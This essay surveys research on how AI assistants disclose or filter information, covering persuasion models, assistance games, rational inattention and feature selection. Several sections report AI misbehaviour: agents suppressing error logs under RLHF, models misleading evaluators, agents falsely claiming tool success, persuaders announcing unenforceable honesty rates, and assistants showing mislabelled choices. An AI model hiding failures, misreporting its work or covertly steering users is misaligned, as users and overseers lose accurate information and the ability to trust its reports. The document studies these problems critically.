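As commitments, the rules resemble the announced plans in the experiment, with an unknown ρ. Training may not make a model follow them reliably, and the developer can revise the rules or the model. Suppose an assistant follows a rule of full disclosure with probability ρ and otherwise always recommends the course. A user who acts on its recommendations gets 0.3 + 0.7ρ. That is 0.93 when ρ is 0.9, but only 0.7 when ρ is 4/7, and she could get 0.7 without the assistant. Publishing the rule therefore helps her little unless she knows roughly how often the assistant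 follows it.

She can't learn that from her own conversations, because a single omission is hard to detect. An outside evaluator could test the same model on thousands of cases with known answers and count the unsuitable recommendations. Fixed weights do help here, because the count remains a fair guide to what users will get until the developer changes the model. A published rule combined with regular independent testing probably comes closer to real commitment than either would alone.

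Reputation is a limited safeguard for users. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* notes that, in other models, a sender with only cheap talk can come close to its persuasion payoff if it has enough reason to protect its reputation. But that reputation may be for following the 3/7 policy, in which case users would be right to trust the assistant to follow it but would still gain nothing from the assistant.

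### Language models that announce their own policy

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, had language models use Bayesian persuasion in conversation without any prior commitment. The persuader knows the state and describes its own honesty as part of its pitch. A car seller might say that if the car were bad, there would be an 80 per cent chance they would lie about it and a 20 per cent chance they would admit it. The persuader then says what it has observed and explains why accepting is the receiver's best choice. One version spells out the calculation, and the other makes the same case in everyday language. He, Liu and colleagues compared both versions with a simple baseline and one that used emotional appeals and other rhetorical tactics.

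The table gives the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the receiver accepted. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader. The receivers were also language models, and their instructions explained the concepts of Bayesian persuasion. The models were given payoffs and probabilities in the first column but had to infer them from the story in the second.

| Method | Numbers supplied | Numbers inferred |
|---|---|---|
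| Persuasion with calculations | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Persuasion in everyday language | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Simple baseline | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Rhetorical baseline | 0.38 | 0.74 |

These effects are large, but they can't come from commitment, because nothing holds the persuader to the honesty rate it announces. The receivers evidently took the announced rate at face value. By the cheap-talk argument, a sophisticated receiver would disregard it, because a persuader that wants acceptance in every state would announce whatever rate worked best.

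A further test by He and colleagues suggests that much of the effect comes from the appearance of reasoning. Receivers instructed in Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 per cent of the time when the calculations were correct, and 75 per cent of the time when the format was the same but the numbers were irrelevant to the decision. Acceptance fell to 56 per cent when the calculations were wrong, so the receivers did notice some errors. He and colleagues also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages in pairs, and these participants preferred the Bayesian versions 63 per cent of the time. Some said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they hadn't fully checked them.

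The success rate counts acceptances whether or not accepting was right for the receiver, much as the course developer counts enrolments. Receivers became more cautious when He and colleagues tripled the loss from a bad choice. Acceptance of the version with calculations fell from 96 to 31 per cent, and acceptance of the everyday version fell from 58 to 50 per cent. An assistant trained on acceptance alone might therefore learn to leave out the calculations, which are the part a user could check, when a mistake would harm her most.

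## Why an assistant with the user's own goals may hide information

In the basic model, an assistant that shares the user's payoffs does best by disclosing everything. This result assumes that the assistant can send any message and has nothing to learn from the user, and that the user takes the best action given what she knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that when any of these assumptions fails, even a perfectly aligned assistant may have a reason to hide something. Hiding information for such a reason is not steering, because the assistant gains only what the user gains.

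### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act over several steps and always receive the same payoff. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version. The payoff depends on the state of the world, on what both of them do, and on parameters θ that describe what the person wants. She knows θ, but the assistant starts with only a prior over it and learns more by watching her. The shared payoff gives her a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

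Early studies allowed about ten possible values of θ, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for games that repeat many times. Their average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best joint plan's payoff. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

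The model assumes θ is fixed and known to the person, which is reasonable for someone with settled tastes. Her uncertainty about whether a particular course would suit her can still be modeled as part of the state, as in the basic model. Emmons and colleagues study games in which each party sees only part of the state.

### Hiding versions that won't work

Emmons and colleagues define an assistant's action as interfering with the user's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate payoff but given her a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense. Skipping a slow check to finish a job sooner is not interference under this definition, because running the check would also have delayed the job.

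In the paper's main example, a user asks her computer which of ten versions of a program she can install. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible but cannot tell her. It can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks a version, and her payoff is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. With the full list, she has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, she is certain to succeed.

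Each removal counts as interference because the full list would have told her more about what is available. Yet every optimal pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant, includes such removals, because the assistant has private knowledge. If she could work out everything it saw from her own observations, some optimal pair would involve no interference.

The user can trust the filtered list and still get a working program, but she may conclude that the missing versions don't exist. That hardly matters if a working program is all she wants. A student who saw a list of courses filtered this way, though, might conclude that the college doesn't teach philosophy and stop considering the subject.

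Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, no matter what the assistant hides.

### When hiding an item is informative

Suppose there are only two versions, the user already knows that both are available, and exactly one is compatible. She learns nothing from the full list, because it always names both. If the assistant always removes the incompatible version, the one that remains must be compatible. She can learn this only because the assistant's choice of what to remove depends on what it knows, so she would learn nothing if it removed a version at random.

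Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have followed another policy that had the same effect on the world and on the immediate payoff, but gave more informative observations to a user who knows which policy it follows. In the ten-version example, always showing the full list is not such an alternative, because neither list is more informative than the other. The user can't tell from the full list which versions are compatible, or from the filtered list which of the missing versions are available.

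Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes at the policy level. If a more informative policy would have the same effects on the world as the assistant's policy in an optimal pair, the assistant can switch to it without lowering the shared payoff, by the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. But there are infinitely many policies, and there might always be a still more informative one. They deal with this by choosing, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the person with the least uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy. A more informative policy with the same effects would leave the person with even less uncertainty, so there can't be one.

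A policy chosen this way may still consist of interfering actions. Suppose a thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. An assistant that replaces the reading with its own estimate of the temperature destroys the original signal, but gives the user more information if she knows about the replacement. Users seldom know an assistant's policy in such detail, but for the list of versions, the heading "compatible versions only" would be enough to explain the policy.

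### Showing a false choice to learn what she wants

An assistant may also interfere because it needs to learn something from the user. In another of the paper's examples, she wants to run a job on a computing cluster and can choose between two machines. Some machines on the cluster have graphics processors (GPUs), and the others rely on ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU machine and only a little about the brand. The assistant doesn't know her preferences, and it will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

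Suppose that both machines on offer today are CPU machines. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the preference it will need later. Instead, it can label one of them as a GPU machine and see whether she takes it. In the paper's formal version, the right choice is worth 1 today and 10 later, and the wrong choice is worth 0. If she is equally likely to prefer either type, her average payoffs are:

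| What the assistant does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real options | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shows a false choice | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the real options and asks her | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false label costs her 0.5 today because she chooses by the label and gets her preferred brand only half the time.

When she can't send messages, she and the assistant can still follow an optimal pair of policies without interference, but only by using a code in which her choices signal her preferences. For example, she might pick the first machine whenever she prefers GPUs, whatever its brand. Emmons and colleagues think this is implausible, since she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore what she wants today. They prove that if she takes what she likes best at the time, an optimal assistant must interfere, at the level of both actions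 and policies.

They defend the false choice by arguing that an assistant may have many decisions to make, and asking her each time would be cumbersome. The defence is weak in this example, because asking is better than the false choice unless the bother of answering takes more than 0.5 off her payoff, a tenth of what the answer is worth. The assistant also needs to ask only once, because her preference doesn't change. The defence is stronger when there are many separate preferences to learn. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a robot for oatmeal and then has to answer questions about milk, toppings and the order of the steps.

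Even then, the choices can be real. Ghose and colleagues built robots that steer people towards real decisions where people with different goals would act differently. In a shared cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this approach identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. The assistant on the cluster could likewise wait until a GPU machine was free.

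An assistant that offers the false choice also assumes that the user has a stable preference to uncover. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped their recorded preferences. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. If a user is still working out what she wants, her response may partly reflect how the choice was staged, and the assistant would then act on that response for a long time.

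Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose any interference and let users override it. This works well for the filtered list, which is just as useful to someone who knows it is filtered. It doesn't work for the false choice, because a user who knew the label was false would ignore it. That seems a good reason to accept the filtered list and reject the false choice, even though both serve the user's interests in the model.

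### Users who make more mistakes when options are close

The assistant may have a reason to hide something even if it and the user know the same things. Suppose the user chooses noisily, by the exponential rule (known as Boltzmann choice) from Collina and colleagues' model of competing assistants. If two options differ by d in expected payoff, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where a higher λ means she is more rational. She therefore makes more mistakes when the options are close.

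In the paper's example, a user has to choose between two flags, or settings, for a command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which flag is better. With the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4. When λ is 1, her expected payoffs are

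summary: 4 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 3.93

full page: ½ × 7 / (1 + e⁻⁷) + ½ × 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 3.86.

With the summary, she picks the wrong flag about 2 per cent of the time. With the full page, she almost never picks the wrong one when 7 is at stake, but does so 27 per cent of the time when only 1 is at stake. The summary helps by leaving her unaware that the choice sometimes hardly matters. The calculation does not depend on the length of the page, which is a separate concern for a user with limited attention.

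The advantage of the summary depends on how rational she is:

| Rationality λ | Summary | Full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The full page is better for any λ below about 0.77, so more erratic users should see all the detail. When λ is close to zero, the user's payoff rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the payoffs across her options. That variance is 4 with the summary and averages 6.25 with the full page. An erratic user gains a lot from knowing when 7 is at stake, whereas a fairly rational one would have chosen correctly anyway. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never hurts a sufficiently erratic user, but that it hurts a sufficiently rational one if it never changes which option is best.

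This is a fragile reason to withhold detail. When λ is unknown, showing the full page is less risky, because it leaves her at most 0.09 worse off than the summary would, while the summary can leave her as much as 0.34 worse off than the full page. The result also depends on people making mistakes as the Boltzmann rule predicts, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on human subjects.

Self-interested senders can behave similarly. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) studies a sender that always wants the same action from a receiver who chooses noisily between two options. It finds that the sender reveals less to a more rational receiver. An assistant that gives its most careful users the least detail might therefore be helping or exploiting them.

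### A simulation of product choice

Emmons and colleagues combine private knowledge and noisy choice in a simulation with five products. Each product has two qualities, with scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its value to the user is the sum of the two scores. She sees only one of the qualities and chooses by the Boltzmann rule based on that quality alone. The assistant sees the other quality for some of the products. It can't tell her what it knows, but it can hide products from her. It does best by hiding the products that score lowest on the quality she can't see, counting any score it doesn't know as 0.5.

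Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They first let the assistant see the second quality of two products and varied λ from 0.01 to 100. The average payoffs at the two extremes can also be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | User picks at random | User always picks the best-looking product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
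| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If she picks at random, the assistant does best to hide four products, which makes the choice for her. If she reliably picks the best-looking product, it should hide only one, because the more it hides, the less she can use what she sees for herself. The simulation shows the same shift as λ rises.

The paper also varies how much the assistant knows. If it knows nothing, every product it hides lowers the user's payoff. The more it knows, the more products it should hide, up to a point. For a user who always picks the best-looking product, an assistant that knows the second quality of all five products should hide two or three, which gives her an average payoff of 1.42. If it could tell her those five values, she would average 1.48.

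### What communication removes

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the user any message without penalty, there is an optimal pair in which it takes no interfering actions. For example, it can tell her which versions are compatible and leave the list alone. If she can also send messages to the assistant, there is an optimal pair in which she takes everything at face value and always picks what she likes best at the time, and the assistant never interferes at either level. She can state her preference for GPUs, so the assistant doesn't need the false label.

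Even with two-way communication, an assistant still has a reason to simplify for a noisy user. The theorems assume that the user plays optimally, and in the manual-page example neither party has private information to share. Real messages also take time to read and write, and people and assistants may misunderstand each other. For these reasons, Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even where an assistant can send text.

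An assistant that talks to its user probably has little excuse for filtering a list without saying so. Silent filtering is easier to justify when the assistant acts through a fixed interface, such as a page of search results.

### Training on feedback can reward hidden errors

The assistants in these examples hide things to raise the user's actual payoff. Developers often train real assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards the behaviour that human evaluators prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF can reward a model for hiding its errors if the evaluators see only part of what it did.

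In one example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried. If she thinks hiding is unlikely enough, she prefers this log to one with an error message, and the agent learns in training to hide its failures.

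Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If training leads to a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that evaluators overestimate the policy's results more than they would a truly optimal policy's. Overjustification means that the policy gives up real performance, compared with a truly optimal one, so that evaluators underestimate it less. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaving no time to plan the next steps.

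A similar task has the opposite result in an assistance game. Emmons and colleagues suppose that a program installs successfully half the time and that logging is off. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing and get 0. Without a log, she does nothing, because running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and her expected payoff rises to 0.5. The optimal assistant reveals its failures because its payoff depends on what she does next, not on how its work looks.

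Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the training by modelling what the evaluator believes on seeing a given log. In four toy cases where standard training chose the wrong policy, the correction found the optimal one in three. In the fourth, her feedback contained too little information to identify what she wanted. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the idea with an example in which an evaluator wrongly thinks that a robot hand has grasped a ball. If the developer knows that she believes this, the developer can treat her approval as a reward for grasping the ball instead of for holding the hand in front of it. This work is theoretical, and the main difficulty is still building an accurate enough model of people's beliefs.

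Experiments have confirmed the basic concern. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three to ten minutes to check each answer. Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming.

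*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings made simulated users more satisfied but lowered their payoffs. In one case, the advice included a false claim that televisions had a particular resolution. Liang and colleagues then showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the user's decision before they rated the advice. This raised both payoffs and satisfaction, because the assistant could no longer get a better rating by making the user too optimistic. This suggests asking users to rate advice about a course after they have taken it.

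Current models still misreport failures under some conditions. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a record of a tool failure and asked them to respond to the user. The models wrongly claimed success in 23 per cent of responses. The three models in the original group almost never did so when the request was neutral, but did so 85 per cent of the time when the user insisted on a choice between given answers. Telling the models to be open about failures cut false claims of success to 9 per cent, and requiring them to state the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action separately cut them to under 1 per cent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it, and that most fabrication occurs when they have to infer it. Neither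 paper shows that human feedback caused the errors.

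## Filtering information for people with limited attention

The guarantee that information cannot hurt a receiver assumes that reading it takes no effort. A full answer to a question about a course might include the syllabus, the timetable and two hundred reviews, and few users would read it all. Economists model such readers with rational inattention, in which the receiver chooses how much of the evidence to absorb, and absorbs more only if the improvement in her decision is worth the effort. She knows what kind of evidence she is skipping, and she updates correctly on what she takes in.

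In this theory, the sender's disclosure policy sets an upper limit on what the person can learn. She can choose any less informative policy, as though she added noise to the messages herself, and learning more takes more effort. A well-meaning sender may therefore have a reason to lower the limit, even if the person never makes a mistake with the evidence she reads.

### One issue or several

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a sender who cares only about the quality of the receiver's decision, not the effort it takes her. It proves that full disclosure is best for this sender in every decision problem if and only if there is just one issue, meaning the state has only two possible values. For example, a course might either suit the user or not. All the evidence then bears on that one question, so she can't spend her attention on the wrong thing. She may read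 less than the sender would like, but withholding evidence won't help.

With three or more states, the receiver also has to decide what to learn about. Someone comparing courses might find it easy to learn which ones are dreadful, but tedious to learn which of the decent ones is best. If the sender withholds some of the easy information, the receiver may put her effort into a distinction that matters more for her decision.

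### The exam example

In a second paper, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work out exactly what the sender should remove in one example. A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each statement is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student's answer a can be any number from −1 to 1, and she loses (a − θ)², where θ is the correct answer. Her best answer is therefore the average of θ under her beliefs. Learning takes her an effort of

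κ‖ν − μ‖²,

where μ is her prior, ν is her posterior and ‖ν − μ‖² adds up the squared changes in the three probabilities. A higher κ means that attention is more costly. The teacher cares only about the exam loss.

Suppose two messages would lead the student to beliefs ν and ν′ and answers a and a′. She bothers to tell them apart only if

(a − a′)² ≥ κ‖ν − ν′‖².

The left side measures how much the distinction changes her answer, and the right side measures the effort it takes her to draw it. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that she attends fully to a policy without redundant messages if and only if this condition holds for every pair of messages with neighbouring answers. The teacher can limit the search to such policies, because leaving out what the student would ignore makes no difference.

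Under full disclosure the student could become certain of each answer, and the squared distance between being certain of one answer and being certain of another is 2. Telling true from false changes her answer by 2 and is worth the effort if κ is at most 2, but telling true from uncertain changes it by only 1 and is worth the effort only if κ is at most 1/2. Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ is between 1/2 and 2. A student with the full material then learns only which of "true" and "false" she can rule out. She answers 2/3 or −2/3, and her average loss is 2/9, or about 0.22.

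At κ = 0.7, the teacher can cut this loss to 0.09 by labelling 14 per cent of the true and false statements as uncertain, which Lipnowski and colleagues call downplaying. A statement labelled "uncertain" now has only a 79 per cent chance of being uncertain, so the label takes less effort to distinguish from "true" and "false". The student still answers 0, 1 or −1, so distinguishing the labels benefits her as much as before, and that benefit is now just enough to justify the effort. She makes mistakes only on the statements that the teacher mislabelled.

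As attention takes more effort, the teacher has to mislabel more statements to keep the student's attention. Once κ passes 6/7, the teacher does better by exaggerating, labelling every uncertain statement as true (or every one as false). The student then answers −1 or 1/2, making more mistakes but smaller ones. When κ is above 3/2, the teacher splits the uncertain statements between the two labels, and when it is above 2, the student learns nothing, no matter what the teacher does.

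### Whether the sender counts her effort

The student bears the effort as well as the exam loss, and adding the two reverses the ranking:

| | Exam loss | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.7, full disclosure | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| κ = 0.7, downplaying | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| κ = 1, full disclosure | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| κ = 1, exaggerating | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The student would prefer the full lesson in both cases, whatever the numbers. With the full material, she could have ignored what the teacher removed, but she preferred to study something else. A sender that gave her effort the same weight as she does would therefore disclose everything. At κ = 0.7, the teacher prefers downplaying to full disclosure only if the teacher gives her effort less than about 64 per cent of the weight she gives it.

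So the teacher's filter steers the student, although towards better exam results. It leaves her worse off by her own standards than full disclosure would, and the teacher chooses it because the teacher doesn't have to do the studying. That may be acceptable when other people bear the consequences of her mistakes, as they would if she were training to be a nurse. It is harder to defend when an assistant is advising adults about their own hobbies. A developer could unintentionally give its assistant the same incentive by scoring it on how well users' decisions turn out, without counting the time users spend on those decisions.

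The student in the model also knows that 14 per cent of the true and false statements carry the wrong label. A real student who didn't know this would be misinformed about those statements.

### When the effort lies in decoding the message

In the exam example, effort depends only on how much the student learns about the correct answers. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, assume instead that the effort lies in working out what the sender's message says. Let S be the state, X the message and M what the receiver takes in. Her effort is proportional to the mutual information between X and M, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, which they split into two parts:

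I(X; M) = I(S; M) + I(X; M | S).

The first part is what she learns about the state, and the second is the effort she spends on noise in the message. The teacher's random mislabelling added no such effort in the exam example, but it would here.

In Bloedel and Segal's model, a receiver decides whether to take an action, such as buying a product, whose value to her varies by degrees. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* explains what a sender who shares her view of the action should do. When the action is clearly right or clearly wrong, the sender makes a definite recommendation and leaves out the details. When the stakes are moderate, the sender gives full information. The receiver then gives closer attention to the moderate cases, and more attention in total. An assistant that followed this advice would tell a user to avoid a terrible course without explaining exactly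 how terrible it was, and would lay out all its evidence on the close calls.

This sender also ignores the receiver's effort. If it counted her effort fully, it would again disclose everything, because a receiver who sees the exact state can form the same impression she would get from a noisy signal, without processing the noise. Full disclosure is also best if there are only two states, or if she has a fixed budget of attention. With a fixed budget, she has no reason to save effort, so she and the sender agree on how she should use her attention.

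The sender needs commitment even though it wants the same action as the receiver. Once it knows the state, it has an incentive to exaggerate the stakes to make her pay attention. Bloedel and Segal find that, without commitment, it can credibly tell her at most whether the action is good or bad for her. A helpful assistant that describes every decision as crucial may have the same problem, since users learn to discount the word.

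A sender that wants to sell something may do the opposite and supply too much detail. In Bloedel and Segal's model, a sender that gains whenever the receiver acts uses detailed messages to exploit her inattention, so that more of her mistakes benefit the sender. Bloedel's example is an online retailer that maximises revenue. A long and accurate answer therefore doesn't prove that an assistant is acting in the user's interest.

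A biased sender can also be forced to be more honest when paying attention takes effort. Under the original course assistant's 3/7 policy, the user gains nothing from the advice, so she wouldn't read it if reading took any effort. Suppose reading takes effort worth 0.05 to her. Her gain from the advice is 0.3 − 0.7y, where y is the share of unsuitable courses that the assistant recommends. The assistant has to lower y from 43 to 36 per cent to make the advice worth reading, and enrolment falls from 60 to 55 per cent. The user is no better off, because the extra accuracy only makes up for the effort of reading. Bloedel and Segal also find that, with two states, the sender provides more information than it would if attention took no effort. Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, finds that in applications with an inattentive receiver, the sender does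 best by censoring favourable states.

### Choosing which features to show

An assistant more often filters information by choosing a few facts to show than by randomly relabelling them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case and can show a person at most k of them. The algorithm and the person share an objective, which is usually for her to estimate all the features accurately. The limit k is the most she can take in, so the model does not trade off her effort against that objective.

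A reader's estimates depend on whether she is sophisticated or naive. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm selected these features and draws conclusions about the ones it left out. A naive reader learns from the features she sees but assumes they were selected without regard to their values.

An example adapted from Guo and Spiess shows how much this can matter. Suppose a course has 0 or 1 weekend classes and 0 or 9 hours of homework a week, with all four combinations equally likely. The assistant can show only one of the two numbers. It shows the number of classes if their sum is odd, and the hours of homework otherwise. A sophisticated reader can work out both numbers. If she sees "0 classes", she knows the sum is odd, so there are 9 hours of homework. A naive reader who sees "0 classes" guesses 4.5 hours. Her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the assistant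 had always shown her the homework.

The opposite mistake, treating a sophisticated reader as naive, can be just as harmful. If each number were either 0 or 9, a naive reader would do best if the assistant always showed the same one, such as the first. A sophisticated reader would then have an average squared error of 20.25, although the assistant could have used a similar code to tell her both numbers.

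Guo and Spiess nevertheless recommend designing for the naive reader. A sophisticated reader with correct beliefs does at least as well as a naive one under any given policy, so designing for the naive reader protects against the worse case. The best policy for a naive reader is also much easier to compute. They prove that finding the best policy for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard, even if every feature is a yes-or-no question and the algorithm can show only one. For a naive reader, the algorithm can check every possible shortlist for each case, which is practical when k is small. With 43 features, there are about 13,000 shortlists of up to three, but nearly two billion of exactly ten. For longer shortlists, the algorithm can add one feature at a time, choosing whichever most improves the reader's estimates.

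If yes-or-no features are independent, the best shortlist for a naive reader contains the features whose values are most surprising. Suppose there are a very large number of features, each present in 20 per cent of courses, and the assistant can show a tenth of them. With no information, the reader's average squared error is 0.16 per feature. Showing the same tenth for every course lowers it to 0.144. If the assistant instead works down a list and mentions only features that are present, the error is 0.096 for a naive reader and 0.08 for a sophisticated one, who realises that the features it passed over are absent.

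When features are related, another true fact can make a naive reader's estimates worse. Suppose a course may have an exam or a final project but never both, and the three possibilities are equally likely. If the course has neither, a reader who hears nothing gives the exam and the project a 1/3 chance each, for a total squared error of 2/9. If she learns that there is no exam, she raises the chance of a project to 1/2, and her error rises to 1/4.

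### The housing exercise

Guo and Spiess tested these methods on data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, using a simulated naive reader instead of people. The reader knew how 44 characteristics of a home, including its value, typically vary together. The algorithm could show her any characteristic except the value. Half of the error score came from her estimate of the value and half from her estimates of the other characteristics. A score of 1 is the error when she sees nothing.

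| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Showing ten features chosen for each home led to more accurate estimates than showing all 43. The error was lowest, at 0.13, when the algorithm could show any number of features but stopped once another would have made the estimates worse. It typically stopped at 25.

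Guo and Spiess explain that weakly related features add noise to the reader's estimate of the value. But the algorithm also had the advantage of knowing each home's value, which is easy to miss in the comparison with full disclosure. It picked the features that would bring the reader's estimate closest to that value. If a home was worth more than its features suggested, the algorithm could show the impressive ones and leave out the rest. An algorithm working for an estate agent could use the same method to raise the reader's estimate above the true value while showing only accurate features. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that an algorithm with other goals could deceive people by its choice of features.

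Simulated sophisticated readers, who reason about why the algorithm chose certain facts, did slightly worse than naive ones on the real homes. With three features, their error was 0.26, compared with 0.25 for naive readers. The sophisticated readers did better on artificial homes that fitted their assumptions. Their reasoning therefore helps only if they have a fairly accurate picture of the cases the algorithm chooses from.

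### How people respond to AI predictions

In these models, a filter can help because people don't absorb everything. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how real people's effort and accuracy change when they see an AI's prediction. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, adjusted to be correct on average.

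People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI gave even odds. At even odds, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so they added something the AI lacked. But when the AI put the probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this shortfall to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Correcting that overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

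People who work less when they see a confident prediction might do better without it. Agarwal and colleagues found that this effect was too weak to justify hiding predictions. Accuracy was a convex function of the probability that people saw, so full disclosure was the best policy for the cases that people decided, by the same argument as for a sender with convex value. A second stage, in which people judged 80,000 statements in total, tested five policies:

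| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide, no prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide, with a three-level prediction | 72.5% |
| People decide, with the exact prediction | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with no prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with the prediction | 74.9% |

When people made all the decisions, seeing the exact prediction cut their average time per statement from about 48 to 45 seconds and made them more accurate. The three-level version, similar to a traffic light, worked equally well. An assistant can apparently simplify a prediction greatly without making people's decisions worse.

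Results may differ in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced people's effort by nearly 40 per cent, and people did better with a less precise one. The method also assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI rely on overlapping information. Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment showed a sign of this. People without predictions did 1.6 points better than the first stage implied, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them.

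With a better AI, leaving the final decision to people can reduce accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access gets 86.4 per cent of the statements right on its own. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people who saw its predictions and made the final decisions would get only 83.0 per cent right.

These results come from questions with known answers, and they probably apply less to questions of taste. Someone who trusts her own impressions over an AI's prediction may be overconfident about a fact from Wikipedia and still be right about whether she would enjoy learning the cello.

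### Telling a helpful filter from steering

A user can't judge a filter from what it shows her, because both a helpful shortlist and a manipulative one may contain only true and relevant facts. One safeguard is access to the full record. If the student in the exam example could open the complete lesson as easily as the filtered one, she would study it in her own way and the teacher's filter would stop working. A shortlist for someone who can take in only ten facts would still be useful if she could open the other 33 with a click. A filter that works only while the user can't see the rest therefore serves a goal she doesn't fully share.

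A seller can bury an unwelcome fact in a long record, so access to the record isn't enough. The user also needs to be able to search it, or to have a second assistant with different interests read it for her.

The assistant can also state its selection rule. If the rule is "the ten facts that differ most from a typical course", a user can draw conclusions from what is missing, but she can infer almost nothing from "the most relevant facts". She can't verify the rule herself, but an evaluator with the full record can rerun the selection and compare the results. A particularly useful test would be to change only the fee that the developer earns from a course. If the shortlist changes, the selection depends on something other than the user's interests.

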